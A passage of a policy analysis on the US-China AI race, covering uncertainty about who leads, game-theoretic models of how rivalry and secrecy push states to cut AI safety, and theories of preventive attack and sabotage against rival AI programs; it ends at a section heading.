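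Qian also complains that nobody says how large a lead would be enough. Several people in Washington thought that tighter export controls and better defenses against distillation would make the country more comfortable with pacing, but Qian concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better." A specific number would not be hard to calculate. For example, an official who could accept a 5% chance of being behind, and whose estimate had a standard deviation of five months, would need an estimated lead of about eight months. But anyone who named a number would have to defend it and agree to slow down once the country reached it.

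Some people gain from leaving open the question of who leads. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that companies have used the race with China to argue for export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. In the article, Sacks calls it "an open secret" in Washington that mentioning China gets things done. Andreessen, who made the Sputnik comparison, had also written in an essay against AI safety rules that the greatest risk of AI was China winning global dominance. Transformer grants that some of these advocates sincerely believe their arguments.

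Fear of a rival's breakthrough can go well beyond the evidence. The top recommendation of a congressional commission on China in 2024 was for Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind it "threadbare." The original Manhattan Project was also driven by fear of a rival, though Germany was nowhere near completing a bomb.

### The case for worrying anyway

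Suppose Qian is right about all six perceptions. A careful American official would still have good reasons to worry.

America's true lead over China in frontier AI was probably six to nine months in July 2026, which is short compared with the errors that experts have made. In 1948, American analysts were wrong by several years about the Soviet atomic bomb program, even though their government watched it closely. A much smaller error in estimating the AI gap could mean that the United States had no lead.

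Chinese researchers may also succeed in a way that American analysts aren't watching for. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that recommended the AGI program, told The Washington Times that engineers who can't get the best chips will look for "alternative pathways and novel solutions." ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a plan that some Chinese researchers already have for "embodied" AI, which would act in the physical world and learn from the results. Tests built for language models would measure its progress badly. There is little sign yet that this approach works, but reasoning models also looked unproven to most outsiders until OpenAI released one.

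The stakes may be rising too. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations and let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale. It concludes that democracies have only a limited time to secure their position. The prediction should be discounted somewhat because Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and gains from restrictions on them, but the company also sees unreleased models months before any government does. If the prediction is even roughly correct, the loss in the opening example is very large, and even a few percent chance of it justifies a good deal of insurance.

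The strongest version of the case is therefore that, although China is probably behind, the remaining risk is too great. Qian would reply that this standard has no limit, since no lead brings the risk to zero. A small chance of disaster does justify precautions, but it can justify any precaution unless someone also considers the precaution's downsides and how the rival will react.

### How the lead looks from China

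Chinese officials can make the same calculation about how far behind they are. If a Chinese analyst estimates that China is seven months behind, with a standard deviation of seven months, a bell curve gives a 16% chance that the real gap is 14 months or more. The analyst also knows that American companies test strong models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, which makes a long gap more likely than that.

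At a Washington event on the AI competition in 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University wondered why this had not already done more damage. Krejsa said that if he were Xi Jinping and heard what American laboratories say about transforming the economy, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable." Rinehart (2025) reports in *China's AI Strategy* that the panel largely left the question unanswered. Rinehart's own explanation is in the article's subtitle, "Adoption Over AGI". A government that mainly wants AI in its factories has less to fear from a rival that gets the best model a few months earlier.

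Chinese AI executives openly admit that they are behind. Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic in the next three to five years. Tang Jie of Z.ai thought the gap might even be widening, while Yao Shunyu thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years (The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*). They blamed the shortage of chips and computing power. Unlike Khrushchev, who claimed missiles that didn't exist, these executives acknowledged their weakness. Still, an estimate like Lin's can sound discouraging to the follower and frightening to the leader.

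Officials in Beijing put more weight on the rivalry. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI in state media as the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and the main battleground with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). He also warned that foreign adversaries could exploit AI and that it could threaten Communist Party rule. Xi Jinping has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. In July he told a national conference that AI must always be under human control, and then objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", which Mint read as an attack on American chip controls.

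American officials usually present those controls as a way to keep a lead, and some add that a safe lead would let the United States slow down. To Chinese officials, the controls look like evidence that the United States means to keep China permanently behind, and the natural response is to build a Chinese chip industry. President Trump's statement in September that "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so" supports the Chinese reading better than the American one.

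Chinese observers make Qian's mistakes about the United States too. An essay on China-US Focus, a Hong Kong website, treats an American executive order and research plan from 2019 as part of a strategy to lead in AGI, a goal that hardly figured in American policy then. It also calls Stargate, a huge data-center project, the cornerstone of an executive order from January 2025. But President Biden signed that order a week before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at President Trump's White House. The essay treats the actions of two rival administrations and a group of private investors as one long plan. Americans make a similar mistake when they read Beijing's targets, a start-up's release and a provincial subsidy as parts of a single strategy.

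State media can also mistake a think tank's views for the government's. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* discussed military strikes on China's data centers, and the Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treated that discussion as proof that American containment had slipped into "fantasies of force." As evidence of official support, the editorial cited the past White House jobs of a CNAS founder and an author of the report.

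Scholars in China disagree about what the country's goal should be. Huang Ping, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, believes that Americans frame the contest as one that requires absolute victory, and that China should aim for approximate parity by keeping up in the most urgent areas (Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*). Huang expects China to lag in original discoveries and do better at scaling them up. However, each government would need to know where the other stood to recognize parity, and an American official who wants a 16-month lead would consider it a defeat.

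Song-Chun Zhu, a leading Chinese AI researcher, calls the race to general-purpose AI a struggle to control the narrative as well as a technical contest, according to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. Zhu wants China to explore several routes, including models of human cognition and methods that learn from little data, instead of following the American one. On this view, a Chinese official who worries about the frontier gap has already accepted an American definition of the goal. Others look for common ground with the United States. The collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues at Tsinghua University opens with an essay by Xiao Qian that presents AI safety as the area where cooperation still matters.

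### Whether Beijing is trying to build AGI

American fear of a sudden breakthrough depends heavily on what China is trying to do. CNAS considers four ways to interpret Chinese policy and industry and finds that none is enough alone. It describes China's approach as a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

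Other analysts take firmer positions. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April, as on the Brookings podcast, that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. In September 2025, The Wire China had similarly called the story of an escalating race to AGI powerful but misleading. A month later, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argued the opposite. It cited a June 2025 meeting at the industry ministry and the AI Plus plan that followed in August, which tied frontier models to industrial upgrading and set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

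Skeptics also use AI Plus as one of their main pieces of evidence. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate between a believer and a skeptic, the skeptic translates the program's name as "AI + literally anything but AGI." DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had met Premier Li Qiang, and the government report they supposedly discussed promised AI phones and computers. The program's text fits both the believer's and the skeptic's interpretations, and spending on chips and data centers doesn't settle the question because it would serve either aim. An order to pool the companies' chips for a single project would reveal much more about the government's aim.

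The Communist Party's writing on AGI has changed in tone. In mid-November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The essay doesn't call for slowing down. China's cyberspace regulator had already warned in 2025 of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence." Both warnings concern what AI itself might do, whereas Washington mostly fears what China might do with it.

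Chinese AI companies may matter more than the Party's plans. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Yao Shunyu calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea." jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet the prospect of AI far beyond human ability. If that is right, a Chinese company could begin to automate its research without any decision in Beijing, and American analysts watching for such a decision could miss it. The company would still need enough chips to run the experiments.

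## What uncertainty does to the incentive to cut safety

A company or government that fears a rival's breakthrough can respond within days by taking fewer precautions. It can shorten the tests before a release, or train the next model before anyone understands the last one. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to work out how strong this temptation is. In most game-theory models, rivalry makes people less careful. Ignorance of the rival's position makes things worse in some of these models and not in others.

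### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work by modeling a race between teams to build the first true AI, in which the team with the best score always won. Emery-Xu and colleagues later adapted the model to a race between two states and made the outcome depend partly on luck.

In their version, each state starts with a research capability x, a number between 0 and some maximum μ that reflects things like its wealth and military budget. It then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Safety costs speed one for one, so the state's performance in the race is k = x − s. The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance:

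chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, both states are equally likely to win. A state whose performance is 0.1 lower than its rival's wins about 35% of the time at m = 6, but less than 1% of the time at m = 50. Surprise is therefore more likely at low decisiveness, when the state that is behind often wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for a workable idea, and high when they are improving a technology they already understand.

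The winner uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts both states equally. For each state, a safe win is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − η, and a disaster is worth 0. Here η (eta) stands for enmity, or how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. With η = 0.9, a safe win by the rival is worth 0.1, hardly better than a disaster. Enmity can be high because the two states are old enemies, or because the technology would give the winner a great deal of power over the loser.

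Each state therefore tries to maximize

s₁ × (chance that state 1 wins) + (1 − η) × s₂ × (chance that state 2 wins)

Taking more safety precautions makes winning the AI race more valuable but less likely. The American physicists who built the atomic bomb faced this kind of choice when Edward Teller feared that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations.

### What a known lead is worth

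The simplest case to solve is one in which both states know both capabilities and the better performer always wins. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety s. To overtake, the trailing state has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − η)s. The trailing state has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no larger than (1 − η)s, and the most safety the leader can afford is therefore

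s = Δ / η

or full safety, if Δ is larger than η. With η = 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.09 chooses a safety of 0.1 and causes a disaster 90% of the time. A lead of 0.45 brings the risk down to 50%, and a lead of 0.9 brings it to zero. The leader spends its whole advantage on safety and keeps just enough performance to win.

Solving the same equations for lower decisiveness gives a different pattern:

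| Leader's advantage Δ | Disaster risk at m = 6 | At m = 50 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 96% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 62% | 91% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 49% | 56% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 17% | 8% | 0% |

Luck makes close races safer, because cutting corners only slightly improves a state's chance of winning. In a tie, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(mη), so both take full precautions when m is below 2.2. But luck makes one-sided races more dangerous. At m = 6 and a lead of 0.9, the leader takes 95% of full precautions, while the trailing state takes only 30% and wins 18% of the time.

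In this model, the leader gains little by giving up safety if the rival may win through a lucky discovery whatever the leader does. Officials who worry about a sudden Chinese breakthrough usually conclude that the United States should hurry, but in the model that conclusion follows only if hurrying reliably helps.

The model measures a lead in units of performance, which can be roughly converted into months because one unit is the performance a team gives up by taking full precautions. If full precautions would delay the leader by a year, a seven-month lead is 7/12 of a unit, or 0.58. If the better performer always wins, the leader then chooses a safety level of 0.65 and runs a 35% risk. If full precautions took only six months, the leader could take all of them and still be ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, but the comparison shows that the effect of a lead on safety depends on how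 many months full precautions would take.

### When the states know less

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, neither state knows even its own capability, only that both lie somewhere between 0 and μ. In the private case each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, and in the public case each knows both. When the better performer always wins, the chosen safety levels are short formulas, each capped at 1:

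| What the states know | Safety they choose |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ / 2η |
| Only their own | x / (1 + η) |
| Both | Δ / η for the leader |

Their main example uses μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9. Averaged over all the capabilities the two states might have, the disaster risk comes out roughly as follows:

| Decisiveness | Know neither | Know only their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 3 | 0% | 28% | 18% |
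| m = 6 | 5% | 43% | 44% |
| m = 20 | 16% | 49% | 55% |
| Better performer always wins | 20% | 49% | 49% |

An AI race is never more dangerous when states know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, than when each knows only its own. A state cuts safety to make up for being weak only if it knows it is weak.

Public information is safer than private information in less decisive races, but private information becomes safer above about m = 6 in the example. When states know both capabilities, those that are far apart have less reason to cut safety, because the weaker one sees that cutting corners won't help it win. Those that are close enter a race to the bottom. The first effect is stronger at low decisiveness, since even tied states then have little reason to cut safety, but fear of a close rival outweighs it at high decisiveness.

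With private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires both states to be weak, whereas with public information it is enough for them to be close. As μ grows and capabilities spread out, the chance that both are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so a larger μ favors secrecy when the better performer always wins. In that extreme case, the risks with private and public information are almost equal at μ = 1.44, and at μ = 1.9 the risk is 33% with private information and 40% with public. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a stricter condition, μ above 2.84 in this example, but by the formulas secrecy is already safer well below that.

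Armstrong and colleagues concluded more simply that "we'd be better off not knowing". Their model left out luck, so it covers only the last row of the table. Even in that row, public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. With μ and η both at 0.5, the risk is 67% if the teams know everything and 78% if each knows only its own capability. The advice to prefer secrecy therefore depends on the race being both bitter and predictable.

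The actual rivalry between the two countries falls between these cases. Each government can test the other's released models but not the ones it keeps back, and nobody knows how hard AGI will be to build. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively in the position of knowing nothing, because they didn't know which approach would work, even though they knew what resources they had. Laboratories today know much more about what their resources can achieve, which by this reasoning makes them less careful.

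### When the trailing state gambles

In these models, a large lead is reassuring if both states know their positions. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a large lead can be the most dangerous situation. In its model, states learn more about the technology over time, so each can use it now or wait until it knows how to use it safely.

A simplified version shows the trailing state's choice. Suppose that if it waits, its rival will win safely. If it deploys a technology it does not fully understand, it wins with probability p and causes a disaster with probability d, and if neither happens, the rival wins anyway. With the same payoffs as before, the gamble pays when

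p × η > d × (1 − η)

At an enmity of 0.9, the trailing state gambles even if a disaster is eight times as likely as a win. At 0.5, it gambles only if a win is at least as likely as a disaster, and at 0.2, only if a win is more than four times as likely as a disaster.

In the full model, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. One that is very hostile and fairly capable cuts corners on safety. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it no longer has to gamble.

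Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the opposite result, that a closer race is more dangerous, for states that know both their own and their rival's capabilities. The results differ mostly because of timing. In their model, states choose once, and extra safety always reduces speed at the same rate. If a state can wait and learn, catching up gives it a way to compete without the riskiest technology. Which model fits AI better depends on whether China, after catching up, would expect a fair chance of winning later or fear losing right away.

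By the same inequality, making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can encourage people to use it too early, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the trailing state has a 20% chance of winning by gambling. If the gamble carries a 30% risk of disaster, the state waits. If researchers halve that risk to 15%, it gambles, and the overall risk rises from zero to 15%.

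### Whether a bigger catastrophe would slow the race

Many people expect that a large enough danger would make both sides stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two states can each deploy AGI first. The winner takes a prize V after paying a cost I, and the system turns out safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss D:

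- Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D.

The term for the catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is larger than I, however large D is. If the cost is 10 and the system is 80% likely to be safe, each state deploys as soon as the prize exceeds 12.5. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the prize exceeds 37.5 when a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, or 262.5 when it would mean a loss of 1,000. Between 12.5 and the higher threshold, in what Tan calls the "suicide region", each state deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. This range gets wider as the catastrophe gets worse.

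The result depends on the strong assumption that a state holding back gets the payoff of a follower whose rival deploys at the same moment with an equally unsafe system. Waiting doesn't reduce the danger in the model, so the danger can't be a reason to wait. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for mutual restraint and reaches the opposite conclusion. It models a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Each state either races and accepts a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses and makes its own system safe. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C. Unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this loss can be larger than the value of a safe win.

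Their model also includes a number σ (sigma), which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the equations it works like the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10 and σ = 0.2 to m = 5. One of the two states always wins, so σ really measures luck in the race. For two equal states and a prize that goes entirely to the winner, the thresholds are:

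| What a state does | Cost of catastrophe needed at σ = 0.1 | At σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses if its rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

These thresholds separate three of the paper's four "worlds". At σ = 0.1, both states race if a catastrophe costs less than 1.6 times the prize (Preemption), and both pause if it costs more than 8.9 times the prize (Safe Harmony). In between, each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause (Trust). The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 at the same σ, if a catastrophe costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 times the prize, the leader pauses and the trailing state races. More luck lowers the thresholds for equal rivals, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

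Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) agree with Roussel and colleagues about mutual restraint. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, they found that cooperation becomes stable once the perceived downside of hurrying exceeds the advantage of being first. All three papers treat the catastrophe as shared, but they differ over whether one state's restraint can reduce the danger. In Tan's model it can't, because the rival deploys anyway.

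The same comparison helps explain why Emery-Xu and colleagues find so much risk. In the terms that Roussel and colleagues use, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives disaster a cost of 0, which makes it no worse than winning nothing. Someone who believes that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would reject that number and be much less tempted to cut corners. But officials act on how bad they think a disaster would be. If Washington fears Chinese dominance more than an accident, the more pessimistic models may describe its behavior better even if they misjudge the danger.

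### Races without a finish line

All the models so far end when somebody wins. But AI companies keep releasing new systems, and it isn't clear that anyone could date the arrival of AGI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed, while safety research advances at a constant rate below that top speed. Once the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster can occur at any time and would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

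Whether the firms race depends on the size of that danger. A strategy of keeping pace with safety research can last only if the yearly risk of disaster is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety research as a share of top speed, and α − β is how fast profits grow when both firms advance at top speed. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half of top speed, the firms race whenever the risk is below 10% a year. In a middle range above that, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Racing stops being stable only at even higher risk.

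In this model secrecy is harmful. A firm that can hide its progress until it deploys a system can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so breaking an understanding to go slowly becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite view because their teams move only once, so information about a rival can only make a team more or less afraid. When rivals meet repeatedly, each can also use that information to make its own restraint depend on the other's.

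Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be easier when it is less clear who is ahead, but they took that idea from Armstrong and colleagues and did not model it. Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide for rivals who release new models every few months. Their result weakens if one release could settle the contest, because then nobody gets a chance to respond.

Tan describes a version of both views. Reliable monitoring lets a leader slow down if it shows that the rival is far from AGI, but it can push a trailing state to rush out an unsafe system in self-defense if it shows that the rival is about to deploy. Tan calls the second case the "breakout" problem. It suggests that information may be helpful when the end of a race is far away and dangerous when it is near.

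### How well the models fit AI

In all the information cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues solve, states' beliefs are never mistaken. A state may not know its rival's capability, but it knows the true range and reasons correctly from it. Real officials misjudge the lead, as the American estimates of Soviet missiles showed. Emery-Xu and colleagues use that episode to illustrate private information, but the Americans believed a false number, which is more than lacking the true one.

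In the earlier example, the true lead is seven months and full precautions take a year. If the leader wrongly believes it is only three months ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.28 instead of 0.65, and the risk of disaster rises from 35% to 72%. If the real lead is three months and the leader believes it is seven, it still chooses 0.65. A trailing state that knows the truth can then win with a safety level just under 0.40, at a risk of about 60%. Both errors make a disaster more likely than a correct seven-month estimate would, but only overestimating the lead also lets the trailing state win. An official who cares mainly about winning will therefore prefer to underestimate the lead.

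States can also misjudge safety. In Tan's model, a state that thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70% has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to a tenth of the cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, that incentive is 100, which outweighs the cost of 10, so the state would deploy even if the prize were worthless. Both rivals can believe their own system is safer, though they can't both be right. Here a larger catastrophe does affect the decision, by making each side hurry more.

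Treating the United States and China as two unitary states overlooks the companies that make most decisions about safety tests. The United States has several companies at the frontier, and China has dozens of developers. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually increase the danger. If nobody knows any capabilities, and μ and η stay at 1.44 and 0.9, the risk is 20% with two teams and 68% with five. That assumes all teams are equally hostile to one another, which is probably too pessimistic for two companies in the same country.

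The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn of firms rather than states, in which resources used to move faster can't be used to make AI safer. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed. That would make American companies less careful even if China had no AI industry, so uncertainty about China is not the only source of pressure to cut safety.

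The loser of a race can also cause a disaster, and Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version of the model in which both states' precautions affect the outcome. When the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, each state benefits less from its own precautions. In the example with no information, the risk of disaster rises from 20% to 56%. This version fits AI better, since a laboratory in second place still builds and releases powerful systems.

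The basic model assumes that each step toward full safety reduces performance by the same amount. Tan instead assumes that safety grows with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the first year of work makes a system 39% likely to be safe, the third year adds only 14 percentage points. On that assumption, the first months of testing add the most safety for the time spent, so a state under pressure should cut the later ones.

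*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models states as buying both safety and performance, so a richer state can have more of each. This seems closer to how laboratories work than a fixed trade-off between the two, since laboratories can add staff and computing power to both. But a laboratory short of chips still has to choose between testing its current model and training the next one, so the fixed trade-off describes Chinese companies, which are shorter of chips, better than American ones.

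Few studies have tested race models on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. The safe choice moved a player forward one step and the unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also gave a higher immediate payoff, but it carried a growing chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

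The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict what they chose. In later, exploratory analyses, the opponent's choices had the strongest influence. An unsafe choice by the opponent in one round nearly doubled the odds that the participant would choose unsafely in the next.

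The effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often if both players had played safe in the previous round, but this difference was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Being ahead no longer had that effect after a player's own unsafe choice. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices than that falling behind leads people to make them.

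The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the models hurt everyone. And the players could see how far ahead or behind they were, so the experiment can't show whether hiding a rival's progress would have made them more careful or less.

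## When fear of a breakthrough could lead to sabotage or attack

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can also try to stop it. A preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, can be anything from a computer virus in a data center to a war. War does so much damage to both sides that it isn't obvious why a state would start one over a future change in power instead of negotiating. Political scientists worked out an answer well before AI became part of the rivalry.

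### Why a deal may fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asked why states sometimes fail to agree on a settlement that both would prefer to war. Suppose two states dispute something they can divide, such as influence over a region. Each has an even chance of winning all of it by war, and each would lose the equivalent of 10% of it by fighting. War is then worth 40% to each state, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. Because war always destroys something, a division that both prefer to war always exists.

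Rival states can struggle to judge each other's strength because each has private information about its own and may gain by exaggerating, as Khrushchev did about Soviet missiles. Revealing a real capability can also weaken it. A government that proved it could break into its rival's networks would show the rival which flaws to repair.

Bargaining can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. If one state's power is about to fall, its rival may promise to keep sharing equally, but the rival will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, and no court can enforce it. The declining state may prefer to fight while it still has an even chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In a simplified version of Fearon's mathematics, attacking pays when

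w − w′ > c + T

Here w is the share that the declining state can expect from its power today, w′ is the share it expects after the shift, c is its cost of fighting, and T is what the rival can hand over now and can't take back. For a state that can expect half today, three invented cases give different answers:

| Case | Share after the shift (w′) | Cost of fighting (c) | Transfer now (T) | Does attacking pay? |
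|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate shift | 40% | 10% | 5% | No, a drop of 10 is less than 15 |
| Large shift | 10% | 10% | 5% | Yes, a drop of 40 is more than 15 |
| Large shift, and the war may turn nuclear | 10% | 60% | 5% | No, a drop of 40 is less than 65 |

In the second case both states would be better off if the rising one could make a binding promise. Something similar could happen with AI. An American president might sincerely promise never to use superintelligence to coerce China, but Chinese officials would have no way to hold a later president to it. They would also have trouble estimating w′, since nobody knows how much power a breakthrough would bring.

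### Striking at a program that may not exist

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro pointed out in *Known Unknowns* (2014) that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to build weapons. If a rival can see a weapons program, its threat to attack deters the program. Peace breaks down when a state can build in secret, because it may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

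A numerical example shows how often such attacks would hit the wrong target. Suppose 10% of suspected states have a secret program. A warning sign, such as a large unexplained purchase of equipment, appears in 80% of the states that have one and in 10% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 suspects, 80 guilty states and 90 innocent ones show the sign. If a successful secret program would harm a rival ten times as much as launching an attack would, the rival attacks whenever the chance of guilt is above 10%. It therefore attacks all 170, and 90 of those attacks, or 53%, are mistakes.

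Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that have no weapons program. The threat of an effective attack deters most states from starting a program, so a larger share of suspects are innocent. If only 5% of suspects had a program, 70% of the attacks in the example would be mistakes. Debs and Monteiro illustrate their theory with the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, which had no active nuclear weapons program at the time.

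Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe studied the timing of such attacks. Their *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012) found that war over a new military technology is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, likely and durable. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) models one state working on a nuclear bomb while another imperfectly observes its progress. The observer has to act on its estimate of when the bomb will be finished. It can wait while that date seems far off, but the case for attack grows as the date approaches.

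A rough version of the observer's choice looks like this. Waiting another month may produce intelligence that makes the attack unnecessary, but the rival may finish in that month. Let C be the cost of attacking, L the larger loss if the rival finishes, q the chance that the new intelligence clears the rival, and h the chance that the rival finishes first. Waiting is better when

q × C > h × (L − C)

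If L is five times C and q is 30%, the observer waits as long as h is below 7.5%. A rival who is equally likely to finish in any of the next 24 months has a 4% chance of finishing in the next one, so the observer waits. If analysts shorten their estimate to 12 months, the chance rises to 8% and the observer attacks, even if the rival's program has not changed.

Estimates of AI progress have moved by more than that within a year. AI programs are also easier to hide than nuclear ones, which need special materials and plants. METR needed access to Anthropic's internal data to see that the company's research had sped up, and no Chinese analyst has that access. The United States and China therefore both face something like Debs and Monteiro's problem, with American officials worried about a hidden Chinese program and Chinese officials worried about unreleased American models.

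Scholars disagree over whether a faster race would shorten this dangerous period. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania. In one of them, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race could reduce it. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is itself the danger, because it leads to cut corners and may make a state feel it has to strike first. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, openness clearly helps, but speed alone probably doesn't, because a shorter race also raises the chance that the rival will finish next month, which is what leads the observer to attack in the calculation above.

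### How likely a preventive attack is

Whether these theories apply to AI depends on how large a shift in power it would cause and how well an attack would work. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) identified variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applied them to three scenarios. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and concluded that a state is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

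They rank an attack by a state with an AGI monopoly above one by a state about to fall behind, even though the state falling behind has the most to fear. That state would have to attack a rival that is already ahead, before anyone could be sure what AGI was worth. A state with a monopoly would know what it stood to lose, and its AI might make an attack easier and more effective. It is reassuring that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its nuclear monopoly.

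Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that China would want to stop American progress. China might let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology. An attack would then destroy what Chinese spies hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Both possibilities are consistent with a country that cares more about deploying AI than about leading at the frontier.

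Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, think that uncertainty could discourage aggression. They expect the major powers to reach milestones close together, so a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large its lead was or how long it would last, and would have less reason to gamble on a dramatic move. This is plausible for a leader deciding whether to exploit its lead, but it doesn't reassure a follower that has to plan for the worst case.

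Uncertainty also affects war and sabotage differently, because a suspicion too weak to justify war can still justify sabotage. In the earlier example, a state can expect half of the disputed prize. If there is only a 10% chance that a secret program will cut its share to 10%, its expected loss is 4% of the prize, which is too small to justify a war that would use up resources worth 10%. But a covert operation with an even chance of stopping the program would halve the expected loss to 2%. If the operation uses resources worth 1%, the state gains on average, as long as the rival doesn't retaliate. Mueller warns that a small attack on a serious adversary can grow into a large one.

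The targets Mueller lists are data centers, chip factories, power plants, the models themselves, and the people who build or finance them. A state could use missiles, hacking, assassination, blackmail or hidden changes to a model. Many of these methods cost little, so even a small chance of success is enough to make them tempting. States have used or considered nearly all of them against nuclear programs. The computer worm Stuxnet, for example, damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed Iran's enrichment of uranium.

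### A game in which both sides sabotage

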